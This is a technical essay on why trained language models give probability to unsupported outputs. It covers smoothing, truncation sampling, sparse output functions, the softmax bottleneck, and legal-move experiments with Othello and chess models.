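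Since longer embeddings allow longer logit vectors, the bound mainly restricts small models with large vocabularies. Huang and colleagues use the bound to explain why label smoothing helped Llama 3 models with one or three billion parameters less than it helped one with eight billion. The explanation works only if the smaller models were close to the bound.

Weight decay, a common penalty on the squared size of the weights, adds more smoothing. The effect is easiest to see if the penalty applies directly to the four breakfast logits. Adding κ/2 times the sum of their squares to the average loss gives an unseen word the gradient

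gradient on z_v = p_v + κ × z_v

The gradient for an unobserved word's logit is zero when p_v = −κ × z_v, so a word with a negative logit settles at a positive probability. If every example is "tea", each of the other three words settles at about 1.1% with κ at 0.01 and 0.02% with κ at 0.0001. Label smoothing works in a related way. For two outputs, *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) rewrites the smoothed loss as ordinary cross-entropy plus a penalty that grows with the gap between the logits.

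Stopping early also leaves probability on unseen words, because the push on them fades as they become less probable.

A subtler kind of smoothing comes from using each training text only once, as developers of large models often do. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) suggests that the model must then spread its probability across possible outputs, because every update comes from text it has not yet seen. The gradient from a fresh random example is, on average, the gradient of the loss under the source distribution. In that average, "cocoa" has a weight equal to its true frequency, even if no example of it has arrived yet.

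Suppose that 1% of the time, the next word is one that has never followed the context before. If the model reserves a total probability u for such words, the part of its average loss that depends on u is

−0.99 × log(1 − u) − 0.01 × log(u)

This loss is 0.056 nats when u is 1%, 0.092 when u is 0.01%, and 0.127 when u is 10%. Reserving too little or too much probability raises the loss. Training on fresh text therefore tends to push unseen words down as a group only until their total probability matches the rate at which new words really appear, whereas repeated training on the same text would tend to push it to zero. The formula doesn't determine how "cocoa" and "gravel" should divide that total.

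### A trained network as a smoothed distribution

Hewitt and colleagues describe the combined result of all this with a simple model. In each context, they treat the network's prediction as a mixture:

model probability = w × true probability + (1 − w) × smoothing probability

The smoothing distribution is nearly uniform, and the weight w is close to 1 (the suggested value is at least 0.8). An unsupported word gets all of its probability from the smoothing term. If w is 0.8 and the smoothing distribution is uniform over 50,000 words, that probability is 0.2/50,000, or four in a million. Any word with a higher probability must be supported. If this account is right, training has pushed every unsupported word to the bottom of the ranking, and the remaining task is to remove those words.

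They use a 5-gram model smoothed with a uniform distribution to show the danger of keeping the probability that smoothing adds when generating text. The unsmoothed model produces locally coherent text, but a sample from the smoothed one, about a medical condition, runs normally until the word "uncovered" and then turns into a string of unrelated words and fragments. Once the model draws a word from outside the 5-gram counts, the last four words form a context that never occurred in training, so it draws the next word from the uniform distribution alone. The example is an extreme case, because a neural network generalises from similar contexts and can recover better.

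Truncation removes the tail before each word is drawn. Hewitt and colleagues object to top-p sampling because it can remove words that are far too probable to be smoothing. After "Donald", the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 gave "Trump" 96%, so top-p sampling with a threshold of 95% could produce nothing else. Their alternative, η-sampling, keeps every word whose probability exceeds

cutoff = the smaller of c and √c × exp(−entropy of the prediction)

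When c is 0.0009, the cutoff is 0.0009 for a fairly certain prediction and falls to 0.0002 when the entropy is 5 nats and many words are plausible.

Truncation greatly improved the GPT-2 models' scores on MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human text (1 is best). With η-sampling, the smallest model's score rose from 0.589 to 0.880 and the largest model's from 0.882 to 0.942. Top-p sampling did about as well on MAUVE, but people judging which of two endings better fitted the opening of a long document chose the η-sampling ending 53% of the time and the top-p ending 40%.

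The mixture's weakness is that its second term is uniform, while a network's errors also include plausible wrong answers. Hamdan and Yuret found that training on correct answers hardly suppressed these. Such answers can have probabilities far above four in a million, and no cutoff would remove them without also removing good outputs.

### What the tail contains in newer models

More recent measurements suggest that little of the tail is uniform noise. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) checked which words in human-written books, news reports and Wikipedia articles each truncation rule would have made impossible. The table gives averages over five open models, the newest from 2024. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and the last rule in the table keeps every token above a fixed probability.

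| Rule | Model probability removed | Human-chosen tokens removed |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18% | 18.8% |
| Top-p, 60% | 28% | 29.6% |
| Top-p, 90% | 8% | 8.8% |
| Top-p, 95% | 4% | 4.7% |
| Fixed floor of 0.0003 | 4% | 4.2% |

People chose tokens from the tail about as often as the models predicted. If 5% of the models' probability had been uniform smoothing, the fixed floor would have removed about 9% of the probability but still only 4.2% of the human tokens. Under the mixture model, the rounded figures are consistent with a smoothing share of up to about 0.3%, and sampling error could allow somewhat more. Even at 0.3%, about a quarter of 100-token texts would contain at least one token drawn from the smoothing.

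Garcés Arias and colleagues warn that matching totals do not show that a model is calibrated. A model could give too little probability to rare valid words and too much to invalid ones, and the two errors would cancel in this table.

In *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) found another sign that much of the tail is harmless. Nearly all truncation rules keep the top of the same ranking and differ only in where they cut it. Two rules can therefore be run side by side so that they produce identical text until a draw lands on a token that only one of them keeps. With a small Qwen model on school mathematics problems, two common rules had diverged in 73% of cases after 256 tokens and 93.5% after 1,024. Yet across the eight pairs of rules tested for accuracy, the difference was never more than 2.4 percentage points. Tokens near the cutoff come up often in long answers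 and seldom ruin them, although those far below it could do more harm.

How much harm the tail does depends on the temperature, a number that divides all the logits before the softmax. A temperature above 1 makes improbable tokens more likely relative to probable ones. Suppose 50,000 tail tokens each have one ten-millionth of the top token's probability. Together they have about 0.5% of the total probability at a temperature of 1, but 17% at 1.3 and only 0.0005% at 0.7.

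La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested thirteen open models with up to 12 billion parameters at these three temperatures. Six of them lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, mostly because their answers hit the length limit or never reached a conclusion. Truncation recovered most of the loss. Six of the models that kept their accuracy were also tested with truncation, which brought them no clear benefit at 0.7 or 1.0. The largest gain was 3.3 points, and the statistical upper limit on the best gain was 9 points.

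Each test had only 50 questions, and all of the MMLU-Pro questions in the main comparison were about business. The models were also instruction-tuned, and that later training often includes reinforcement learning, so likelihood training may not be the only reason the tail was thin. Still, the tail was small enough that most of these models could answer questions at ordinary temperatures without truncation. The collapse at a temperature of 1.3 shows that the unwanted tokens still had some probability.

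### Output functions that allow exact zeros

Unlike the softmax, some output functions can give a probability of exactly zero. The best known is sparsemax:

probability of an output = the larger of 0 and (its logit − τ)

Sparsemax belongs to a family called α-entmax, which computes each probability by raising the larger of 0 and ((α − 1) × logit − τ) to the power 1/(α − 1), where the threshold τ makes the probabilities sum to one. Setting α to 2 gives sparsemax, and the softmax is the limit as α approaches 1. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) applies α-entmax to a network's attention weights.

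The table applies these functions to the logits of the half-trained breakfast model: 3, 2, 1 and −2.

| Output function | tea | coffee | cocoa | gravel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 66.2% | 24.4% | 9.0% | 0.4% |
| Entmax with α = 1.5 | 83.1% | 16.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Sparsemax | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparsemax, logits halved | 75.0% | 25.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Sparsemax, logits quartered | 58.3% | 33.3% | 8.3% | 0 |

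Dividing the logits by four rules out "gravel" while keeping "cocoa" possible, as we want. This works only because the model already ranked "gravel" last and someone chose the right scale. *Sparse Activations as Conformal Predictors* (2025) describes using temperature this way to control how many outputs get zero probability.

*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) uses sparsemax only when generating text, as an automatic form of truncation. Training with sparsemax is harder because if "coffee" has a probability of zero and then occurs, its log-loss is infinite, the same problem n-gram smoothing was meant to solve. Sparsemax and entmax therefore have their own losses, which stay finite, so training with them is no longer ordinary maximum likelihood. Under these losses, the gradient on the logit of an unobserved output is again its probability, so once the probability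 of "gravel" reaches zero, further absences have no effect on it. Developers also can't use perplexity to compare models, because it becomes infinite if even one output that occurs was given a probability of zero.

### How to measure the smoothing

To measure how much of the probability in a model's tail comes from smoothing, researchers need a source whose true probabilities they know. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) trained networks on text from such a source, drew 500,000 new sequences from it, and compared the probability each network gave them with the true one. The networks gave most of these sequences too little probability, and the error was worse for rarer sequences. The missing probability must have gone to other sequences, but the test can't show whether the source could produce those, because it only used sequences that the source did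 produce.

The other half would be to sample from the trained network and check whether the source could have produced each output. The source would have to give some outputs a probability of exactly zero, so it could be a grammar or a truncated language model, but not an ordinary softmax model. For each context that occurred in training, the off-support mass would be the total probability the network gives to tokens that have zero probability in the source. For ordinary text, the nearest substitute is to sample from a model's low-probability tokens and ask people whether each one could continue the passage.

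Repeating the experiment with weaker weight decay, longer training or several passes over the same text would then help identify why the model gives probability to forbidden tokens. If smoothing is the cause, that probability should be spread almost evenly over the forbidden tokens and should shrink as smoothing is reduced. If it persists, or is concentrated on forbidden tokens that resemble permitted ones, the likelier causes are generalisation from similar contexts and limited capacity, such as the rank limit of the output layer.

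## How limited capacity puts probability on unsupported outputs

Smoothing leaves some probability on outputs that a model could otherwise rule out. A model with limited capacity may be unable to rule them out even with more data, because suppressing them in one context would also suppress them in another where they are needed.

### Contexts that share a representation

Suppose that "tea" always follows "With breakfast she drank a cup of", and "gravel" always follows "The truck delivered a load of". The two contexts are equally common, and the model bases its prediction only on the last word, "of". It must therefore give the same distribution, q, in both. Its average loss is

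−½ × log q(tea) − ½ × log q(gravel)

The training loss is lowest when the model gives each word a probability of one half, and more examples would not change that optimum. Half of the model's breakfast sentences then continue with "gravel" and half of its truck sentences continue with "tea", so half of its total probability is on unsupported outputs.

The softmax gradient from the breakfast examples still pushes the logit of "gravel" down. The gradient of the loss with respect to that logit is 0.5 for each breakfast example and −0.5 for each truck example, so the two cancel. The absence of "gravel" from the breakfast sentences is evidence against the word, but the model can't apply that evidence to breakfast alone.

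*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a similar example for trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and the same sentence beginning with "He" should continue with "his mind". A trigram model uses only the words "out of" in both cases, so it gives the same probabilities. If it gives "her" probability q and "his" probability 1 − q, it is wrong with probability 1 − q after "She" and q after "He", which averages to one half for any q. No other loss could lower this average, so likelihood training is not the cause of the error.

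The choice of loss matters when the merged contexts have some outputs in common. Let w_c be the share of the examples that come from context c, and p_c(x) the frequency of output x in that context. The average loss is then the cross-entropy between q and the weighted average of the p_c, so the optimum is that average:

q(x) = sum over merged contexts of w_c × p_c(x)

The average gives positive probability to every output that has positive probability under any p_c, so an output that is possible in one context gets some probability in all of them. The error is largest in rare contexts. If the breakfast sentence were 99 times as common as the truck sentence, "gravel" would have a probability of only 1% after the breakfast sentence, but "tea" would have a probability of 99% after "The truck delivered a load of".

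Suppose the two contexts are again equally common, but "water" makes up half of the data in each. The table compares the likelihood optimum with a model that always answers "water".

| Model | tea | gravel | water | Off-support mass | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood optimum | 25% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.347 | infinite |
| Always "water" | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | infinite | 0.693 |

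Minimizing the reverse KL would put all the probability on "water", the only word that both contexts permit, and none on "tea". In the original example, the contexts have no word in common, so the reverse KL is infinite for every shared distribution and cannot rank them.

### Learners confined to a model class

*Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) proves that a model learned from positive examples alone can still produce nonsense. The paper attributes the nonsense to "model error", which occurs when the true distribution lies outside the class of models available to the learner. For example, a trigram model of the *Wall Street Journal* produces sentences that make sense for only a few words at a time.

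As another example, suppose outputs are squares in a ten-by-ten grid, and each available model picks evenly from the squares in some rectangle. The valid outputs are the 19 squares in the left column and bottom row. Maximum likelihood selects the smallest rectangle that contains all the data, since a larger one would give each example less probability and a smaller one would give some example a probability of zero. With enough data, the smallest rectangle is the whole grid, and 81% of the model's outputs are invalid. A rectangle covering just the left column would produce no invalid outputs, but it would miss nine of the valid squares.

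Hanneke and colleagues therefore cap the loss on each example, so that giving one zero probability no longer makes the loss infinite. They also let the learner ask whether any output it chooses is invalid, which amounts to explicit negative evidence on request. The learner must produce almost no invalid outputs and achieve a loss nearly as low as that of the best fully valid model in the class.

Even with this help, a proper learner, which must return a model from the class, can need exponentially many questions. In the proof, each output has d features, each on or off. Every training example has exactly one feature on, and all features are equally common. In effect, each model in the class has a list of permitted features and switches each of them on or off at random. An output is valid if fewer than d/6 of its features are on, or if every feature that is on belongs to a hidden list of d/3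 features.

To match the best valid model, the learner has to find the hidden list. The training examples don't help, because they would look the same whatever the list was. Questions help very little. Hanneke and colleagues show that, with d features, there are at least exp(d/216) possible lists that overlap so little that one question can eliminate at most one of them. With 10,000 features, finding the hidden list would take more than 10^19 questions.

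They also describe a simpler case, restated here with the breakfast words. Every available model gives half of its probability to "tea" and the other half to one other word. The data are all "tea", and the only other valid word is "cocoa". Every model has the same likelihood, so the data don't favour "cocoa" over "gravel". With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a proper learner, which must choose a model from this class, would have to ask about roughly 25,000 words on average to find "cocoa". A learner free to leave the class could answer "tea" every time.

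Hanneke and colleagues prove that learning works in general when the learner may return a model outside the class. Their learner finds the best model in the class that gives no probability to anything on a list of known invalid outputs. It then samples from that model and checks whether any of the samples are invalid. If none are, it stops. Otherwise, it adds the invalid samples to the list and fits again.

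If this hasn't succeeded after a set number of rounds, the learner picks one of its earlier models at random and filters that model's outputs. An output passes only if some later model could also have produced it, and the learner replaces any other output with one it knows to be valid. The filter removes most invalid outputs. If the chosen model often produced invalid outputs that a later model shared, the learner would probably have found one through its questions, and the later model would have excluded it. The filter rejects few valid outputs, because one fails only if the learner picks the last model that could produce it. The number of questions grows logarithmically with the number of models in the class and only polynomially with the required accuracy.

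The impossibility result shows how much the guarantee for maximum likelihood depends on the class containing the true distribution. But it is a worst case built around an awkward class, so it doesn't establish that language models face as severe a problem. The practical equivalent of the escape from this result is to check outputs after generation. For example, Hanneke and colleagues suggest using a LaTeX compiler to check mathematical formulas automatically, because a model that keeps track of only a few characters can't match braces that are far apart.

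### The softmax bottleneck

A language model's output layer limits which next-token distributions it can represent. Each logit is the dot product of a token's output vector and the context's embedding, both with d entries, so the logits for all V tokens in the vocabulary are a linear combination of the same d vectors in every context. This limit is called the softmax bottleneck. In GPT-2 XL, V is 50,257 and d is 1,600.

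The smallest example has three words and a width of one. Suppose three contexts each permit a different pair of the words "tea", "coffee" and "gravel". Each output vector is a single number, so one word must lie between the other two or coincide with one of them. The context multiplies all three numbers by the same factor, so it can never make the middle word's logit lower than both of the others, and the model can't fit the context that forbids that word. With a width of two, the output vectors can form a triangle, which allows any of the three words to have the lowest logit.

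*Stolen Probability* describes how the geometry of output vectors can limit a word's probability. If a word's vector lies inside the region enclosed by those of other words, it can never be more probable than the most probable of them. The same geometry limits how far training can suppress the word, since it can never be less probable than the least probable of them.

Suppose the output vectors are single numbers, 1 for "tea", 0 for "gravel" and −1 for "coffee", and the data for the breakfast context are 70% "tea" and 30% "coffee". With these vectors fixed, the loss is lowest when the model gives "tea" 55.4%, "coffee" 15.4% and "gravel" 29.2%. Training could reduce this error only by moving the output vectors, which may make predictions worse in other contexts. In such a case the separability condition fails, so training can't drive the probability of every unseen token towards zero.

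### What truncation can repair

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) gives a condition under which removing improbable tokens leaves only supported ones. Its first theorem assumes that the model gives every supported token at least a fraction r of its true probability. The supported tokens then have a total probability of at least r, which leaves at most 1 − r for unsupported ones. Any threshold of 1 − r or more therefore removes every unsupported token.

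The assumption is very strict at the thresholds people use. By this argument, a threshold of 0.001 is safe only if no supported token, however rare, loses more than a thousandth of its probability. If tokens can lose a tenth, the threshold has to be 10%, which would remove nearly every token in a context with many possible continuations. There is little reason to think that real models meet the theorem's condition for safe truncation.

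Their second theorem uses the bottleneck. If training has found the best embedding for a context, the gradient on that embedding is zero:

sum over tokens of (model probability − true probability) × output vector = 0

The average output vector is then the same under the model's distribution and the true one. In the width-one example, it is 0.4 for both (0.554 − 0.154 for the model and 0.7 − 0.3 for the data). Any distribution with this average could be the true one. If every such distribution gives a token positive probability, that token must be supported.

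Finlayson and colleagues combine the two tests. Suppose we also know that no true probability is more than twice the model's. "Gravel" could still have a true probability of zero, because the split of 70% "tea" and 30% "coffee" has the right average. "Coffee" could not, because without it an average of 0.4 would require 60% on "gravel", which is more than twice the model's 29.2%. The combined test therefore keeps "coffee" and rejects "gravel", although the model gives "gravel" nearly twice the probability of "coffee". A probability threshold could not do this, because any threshold low enough to keep "coffee" would also keep "gravel".

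After the word "Taylor", GPT-2 XL gave the fragment "Sw" a probability of 0.22% and the surname "Hanson" 0.17%, yet the method rejected "Sw" and kept "Hanson". Finlayson and colleagues suggest that "Sw" got its probability because its output vector is similar to that of "Swift".

The practical gains were small. The full calculation took over a minute per token, so the researchers reduced the constraints to about 20 dimensions. When truncation was strict, the method beat η-sampling by 1.8 to 2.8 points out of 100 on MAUVE for all four sizes of GPT-2. With each method at its best setting, neither consistently scored higher. Using more dimensions improved the score, which supports the view that the bottleneck causes some errors.

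The success of ordinary truncation is weaker support for that view, because it could have other explanations. *Foundations of Top-k Decoding for Language Models* (Noarov, Mallick and colleagues) develops a theory of top-k sampling from the intuition that true distributions are sparse and the model's probabilities are noisy, but that noise could come from somewhere other than the output layer.

### Is the output layer the main limit?

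Recent work suggests that narrow output layers are less restrictive than the width-one example implies. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, prove that even random output vectors allow accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of the most likely tokens. If these include all of a context's supported tokens, and the model gives the supported tokens a total probability of 99%, only 1% remains for unsupported tokens.

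The post *neural networks learn bloom filters* describes a tiny network trained to output short lists of tokens from a vocabulary much larger than the network's width. Each token acquired a code of ones and zeros, and the hidden layer combined the codes of the permitted tokens. In such a scheme, an unsupported token gets a high logit only if the combined code happens to have a one everywhere that token's code does.

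Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, tested the limit on real text using Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. Izzo compared the models' predictions with the actual next-token frequencies in those data, then removed the rest of the network and directly fitted the output vectors and an embedding for each of about 84,000 contexts. With embeddings of width 2,560, this direct fit matched the data more closely than any of the trained models, including one with 12 billion parameters.

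The output layer was therefore not the main reason the trained models missed these frequencies. However, the free fit had to match only 84,000 contexts, whereas a real model makes about 300 billion predictions in training. It is not known whether the same width would suffice for all of them.

Some of the mismatch was desirable, because many of the worst-fitting contexts occurred only once or twice, and a model should give some probability to continuations other than the one or two in the data. But the models also fit poorly on some very common contexts with many possible continuations. The code fragment "@Expose private String" occurred 14,151 times, yet 79% of the 12-billion-parameter model's probability would have to move to match the data. Among contexts that occurred at least 10,000 times, the mismatch rose strongly with the unpredictability of the next token (a rank correlation of 0.81).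 These figures include errors in the proportions of tokens that did follow a context, so they do not isolate the probability given to tokens that never did.

*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) studied small transformers trained on artificial data with known probabilities. The logarithm of the KL divergence was approximately linear in the logarithms of the effective number of possible next tokens and the context's frequency.

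Training can also fail to find a solution that the network could express. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, point out that the output layer compresses the gradients on all V logits into d numbers before they reach the rest of the network. In five model families, this compression removed 95–99% of the gradient's size. The output vectors still receive the full gradient, so the compression affects only the layers beneath them.

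Godey and Artzi trained eight models with the same two-billion-parameter network but output layers of different widths, from 32 to 4,096. The widest model needed a sixteenth of the training to reach the narrowest model's final loss. Widening the layer changes both what it can express and which gradients it passes back, so they also designed a task that even a narrow layer can express. In their artificial language, SpamLang, every sequence repeats one symbol, so after the first symbol only one continuation is supported. They prove that a width of two is enough to express this pattern.

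A transformer with a width of 576 learned SpamLang easily when the vocabulary was small. With 131,072 symbols, it did not converge properly at any learning rate tested, and a sample from it included unsupported symbols. This shows that probability can remain on unsupported outputs even when the output layer could remove it. Gradient compression may not be the only cause, because the total amount of text was fixed, so each symbol occurred about 40,000 times with the smallest vocabulary but only about 300 times with the largest.

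### Do larger models solve the problem?

These problems may be limited to small models. A larger network can distinguish more contexts and usually has wider embeddings, so it should merge fewer contexts that need different predictions. Direct measurements of the probability that models put on unsupported outputs are scarce, because in ordinary text few continuations are certain to have zero probability.

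Tokenisation rules out some token sequences. If a tokeniser always turns the word "tea" into a single token, the word never appears in the training data as "t" followed by "ea". *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) proves that such sequences have zero probability in the true distribution over tokens, and observes that trained models still assign them a small probability.

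*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) measured how much loss these invalid tokens cause in two sizes of OLMo2 by comparing each model's normal loss with its loss when those tokens were masked out. The difference is the leakage term of the forward KL. The last column assumes four bytes per token.

| Model | Total loss (nats per byte) | Loss from invalid tokens (nats per byte) | 100-token outputs affected |
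|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 1B | 1.056 | 0.000291 | about 11% |
| OLMo2 7B | 0.792 | 0.000208 | about 8% |

The model with seven times as many parameters had a 29% smaller leak, only slightly more than the 25% drop in total loss. Two models can't establish a trend, but the leak appears to shrink gradually as models grow rather than disappear at a certain size. These zeros are also unusually easy to learn, since they follow from a fixed rule that applies throughout the training data.

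Leaks can be much larger in specialised models. *Using Prosody to Predict Syntactic Structure* (2026) trained models to write out the grammatical structure of spoken sentences using only brackets and grammatical labels. Models that predicted the full structure gave illegal tokens an average of 15.7% of their probability for planned speech and 11.7% for spontaneous speech. Models conditioned on the brackets gave them at most 0.001%. Tokens that are neither brackets nor labels are illegal at every step, so a single direction in the embedding could suppress them. The rank of the output layer therefore probably doesn't explain the large leaks.

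*Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* gives another reason to doubt that model size alone explains these errors. The training text came from a medium-sized GPT-2 model, so a second model of the same size could in principle reproduce the source exactly. Yet a medium-sized model underestimated the probability of new sequences only slightly less than a small one did, and the gains from extra data levelled off. The model also gave too much probability to sequences that had been heavily altered by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens, with up to 30 edits per sequence. These sequences were not strictly unsupported, because the source was itself a softmax model and so gave them some probability, but the error can't come from a lack of capacity.

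A model can also represent a context better without being larger. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* discusses counting the letters in a word, which is hard for a model that receives tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of individual letters. DeepSeek-R1 solves the problem by spelling the word out first, which puts the missing information into the context. Izzo's results are consistent with this, since among common contexts with many possible continuations, the largest model fitted longer contexts better.

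### How to tell the causes apart

The previous section's experiment measures off-support mass on text from a source whose zero-probability outputs are known. It could also separate the limits of the output layer, the context representation and the optimiser. The source would be an artificial grammar with a list of internal states, each of which permits only certain next tokens. This time, researchers would hold weight decay and other smoothing constant.

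To test whether the output layer is too narrow, researchers would discard the rest of the network and fit the embeddings and output vectors freely at the same width, as Izzo did, but for every training context. The layer would be too narrow if substantial probability remained on unsupported outputs however long they ran the fit.

Training the full network again with the grammar's current state added to each context as an extra token would test the context representation. If the probability on unsupported outputs then fell to the level of the free fit, that would mean the original network had failed to work out the state from the preceding text.

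That failure could mean either that the network was unable to compute the state or that training did not reach the right weights. To tell which, researchers could set the weights by hand to a solution, where one is available, and then continue ordinary training without the extra token. If the off-support mass stayed low, the network had enough capacity and the original failure was due to optimisation. Repeating all three tests at several model sizes would show which limits a larger model relaxes.

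## Whether suppression carries over to new contexts and similar outputs

A network may apply what it learns in one context to others, even if it has enough capacity to treat each context separately, because all its predictions depend on the same weights. When "tea" follows the breakfast context, training changes weights that also affect the probability of "cocoa" in that context and of "gravel" in every other context. These side effects can lower or raise the probability of an unseen output.

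### How one example changes the other outputs

With w_v for the output vector of an output v and h for the embedding of the context, the logit is

z_v = w_v · h

The earlier gradient treated each logit as free to move by itself. Here, training can change the logits only by changing the vectors. If the target is y, one step of gradient descent with step size η makes these changes:

change in w_v = −η × p_v × h, for every v except y

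change in h = η × (w_y − w̄)

Here w̄ is the average of all the output vectors, weighted by the model's probabilities. The embedding moves towards the target's vector and away from this average. For a small step, the combined effect on the logit of any output except the target is

change in z_v ≈ η × (−p_v × |h|² + w_v · (w_y − w̄))

where |h|² is the squared length of h. The first term comes from the output's own vector and always lowers the logit. The second comes from the shared embedding and can have either sign. It is positive if w_v has a larger dot product with the target's vector than with the average vector, as it usually does when v resembles y.

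The first term is proportional to p_v, so it is tiny for an improbable output. The second term doesn't have this factor, so whether an improbable output's logit rises or falls depends mostly on which other outputs it resembles.

Suppose the output vectors are (2, 1, 0) for "tea", (2, −1, 0) for "coffee", (2, 0, 0) for "cocoa" and (−2, 0, 0) for "gravel". The first entry separates drinks from gravel, and the second separates tea from coffee. The embedding of the breakfast context is (0, 0, 1), so all the logits start at zero and each word has a 25% probability. The next example is "tea", and the step size is 0.1.

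| Output | Effect of its own vector | Effect of the embedding | Change in logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | +0.075 | +0.300 | +0.375 | 32.2% |
| coffee | −0.025 | +0.100 | +0.075 | 23.8% |
| cocoa | −0.025 | +0.200 | +0.175 | 26.3% |
| gravel | −0.025 | −0.200 | −0.225 | 17.7% |

With independent logits, the same step would have lowered "coffee", "cocoa" and "gravel" to 24.4% each. Here an example of "tea" makes "cocoa" more probable, although "cocoa" never occurs in the data. The logit of "coffee" also rises, but by less than the average of 0.1, so its probability falls.

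The benefit to "cocoa" fades as training continues. Once the model gives nearly all of its probability to drinks, the first entry of the average vector is also close to 2, so "cocoa" gains nothing more from being a drink. Further examples of "tea" then lower the probability of "cocoa". This fits Zhao and Thrampoulidis's argument that networks learn the strongest patterns first. In this example, the network learns that a drink comes next before it learns which drinks occur.

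The same step also affects other contexts. In a context with embedding h′, the change to the vector of "gravel" changes its logit by −η × p_v × (h · h′), where p_v is the probability of "gravel" in the breakfast context. If "On the night train the surgeon poured himself a mug of" has an embedding similar to that of the breakfast context, the dot product is positive and the logit of "gravel" falls there too. If the two embeddings are at right angles, this change is zero, and if they point in opposite directions, the logit rises.

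In a real network, training changes a context's embedding only by adjusting the layers that compute it, which also changes the embeddings of other contexts. The formula is therefore a simplification, and the second term may be larger, smaller or of the opposite sign. Whether suppression carries over in practice depends on which contexts and outputs the network represents as similar.

### Legal moves in Othello

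Board games provide a clean test because their rules determine exactly which outputs are valid. If a model trains only on legal games, its training data contains no illegal moves and no labels marking moves as illegal. Most of the positions it is later tested on are new, but the illegal moves are familiar outputs, since a move that is illegal in one position is legal in many others, just as "gravel" is a normal word after "a truckload of".

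Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on Othello, a game in which each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs. The model received only lists of moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares that players can fill. They then tested the model on games it had not seen and measured how often its most probable next move was illegal.

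| Training data | Most probable move is illegal |
|---|---|
| None | 93.29% |
| About 112,000 championship games | 5.17% |
| 20 million games of random legal moves | 0.01% |
| 20 million random games, with one of the four opening moves missing | 0.02% |

The last row is the strongest evidence that suppression carries over. Leaving out one opening move removes a quarter of all possible games, yet the error rate barely changes. The model receives only the list of moves, so every list that begins with the missing opening is new to it, even though some of the same board positions can still arise from the other openings.

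Li and colleagues also found a possible reason. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares for the model trained on random games, 9.4% for the one trained on championship games, and about 26% for a network with random weights. When they edited this activity to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to suit the new board. A network that represents positions by the state of the board can apply the same suppression to any sequence of moves that leads to a similar board.

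The set of random games was almost 180 times as large as the set of championship games and also covered a wider range of moves, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of having more data. Expert players avoid bad legal moves, so their games contain less information about what the rules permit.

### How much data chess models need

*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) had already reported similar results for chess, which has more complicated rules. It found that transformers can learn to track pieces and predict legal moves with high accuracy if trained on enough games.

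In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess models with 86 million parameters each, using different datasets and training objectives. On test games, the models trained on 500,000 games predicted a legal move 94.65% to 96.71% of the time. The models trained on the largest datasets, of 8 to 16 million games, did so 99.75% to 99.98% of the time.

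The models also played against opponents, always choosing the move to which they gave the highest probability. Against an opponent that made random legal moves, models trained by ordinary next-token prediction on 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random games made an illegal move in 95.4%, 85.4% and 67.3% of games, respectively. These three datasets differ mainly in size, so the amount of data itself affects how often the models make illegal moves. The results also show how small error rates add up over a long game.

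The best models were trained on games between people, but they depended heavily on familiar positions. Balogh and Jelasity tested a model trained on 16 million such games from the chess website Lichess after different kinds of openings. One opponent played at random, and the other chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to any single illegal reply.

| Opening | Games with an illegal move, random opponent | Games with an illegal move, error-seeking opponent |
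|---|---|---|
| Ten moves from a training game | 10.7% | about 38.5% |
| 20 random legal moves | 24.4% | 66.7% |
| 40 random legal moves | 36.0% | 78.5% |
| 60 random legal moves | 49.5% | 86.4% |

The suppression of illegal moves carries over to new positions but weakens as positions become less like those in training. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) cites this weakness as a reason to add reinforcement learning that rewards chess models for legal moves.

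The internal mechanism is also less clear in chess than in Othello. Balogh and Jelasity found that training a model to report the board state hardly reduced its illegal moves. When a model made an illegal move, a probe could often still recover the board accurately enough to show that the move was illegal. Those models contained information about the board that they did not fully use in choosing moves.

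### When a whole kind of position is missing

A more demanding test is to remove every training example from one kind of context. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, did this with check in chess, when a player's king is under attack. The player must end the attack at once, so any otherwise legal move that fails to do so is illegal.

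In one chess experiment, the replies to check stayed in the games but were excluded from the loss, so the model was never trained to predict them. When in check, a model with 64 million parameters gave 48% of its probability to moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a model trained on all the moves. The suppression of illegal moves in other positions therefore did not fully carry over to positions in check. This is understandable, because moves that ignore the check are legal on most boards that look similar.

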